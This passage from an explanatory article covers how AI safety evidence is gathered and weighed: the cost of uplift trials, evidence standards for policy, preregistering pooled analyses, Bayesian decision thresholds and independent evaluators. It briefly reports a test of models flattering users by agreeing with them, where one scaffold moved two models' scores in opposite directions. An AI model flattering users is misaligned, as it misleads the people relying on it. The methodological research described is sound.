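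Finding people to run such trials is harder than paying for them. This trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. But it occupied four people for over a year. Studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research.

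Righetti observes that almost everyone agrees in principle that AI policy should be evidence-based, but policymakers want a clear yes or no and trials produce results with caveats. People disagree about what to do until the evidence is clearer. Requiring proof of danger before acting means giving little weight to the harm from missing a real danger, while requiring proof of safety means giving little weight to the harm from false alarms. The data alone cannot justify either requirement. Righetti would rather spend less effort proving that today's models are safe and more on learning to recognise dangerous future ones, which is a reason not to demand a large equivalence trial for every release.

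### Keeping pooling honest

The best protection against selective pooling is to preregister the pooled analysis, including how large an effect matters and what probability would justify action. Setting these thresholds in advance also stops a developer from raising them after an unwelcome result.

According to Gringras, preregistration is almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation. His study shows why it would help. He listed 29 choices a researcher could make during the analysis, and one of his checks compared 384 combinations of such choices. Detecting refusals by keyword search instead of with a language model judge would have changed his conclusions on four of five exploratory findings. Researchers can still change a registered plan openly. After registering the study, Gringras realised that one set of questions didn't measure a safety property, so he added a replacement, kept the original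 questions as a comparison and disclosed the change.

Researchers also need to register every trial when it starts and publish its results however it turns out. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the pool includes every trial or only those that support the conclusion.

The pooled figure shouldn't replace the separate results. On one of Gringras's tests, which measured whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging the two changes would suggest that the scaffold had almost no effect. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is too unreliable to use in deciding whether to release a model. Results that measure the same outcome can be averaged, but the analyst still has to check whether the average describes any system people will use.

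Analysts who use priors can report the prior at which the decision changes, so that readers can see whether their disagreement about the prior matters. If the bar for action is a 10% probability of benefit, the toy trials justify action for anyone who initially gave a 10-point benefit, as opposed to none, more than a 0.4% chance. If the alternative to no benefit is instead a wide range of possible benefits, the Bayes factor is 9, as in the earlier example, and the initial probability must exceed 1.2%.

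Finally, someone with no stake in the answer should pool the evidence, which rules out both developers and groups that campaign about AI risk. Righetti suggests that companies could jointly fund trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Independence also matters for the tools. Gringras built his testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, and he asks another team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.
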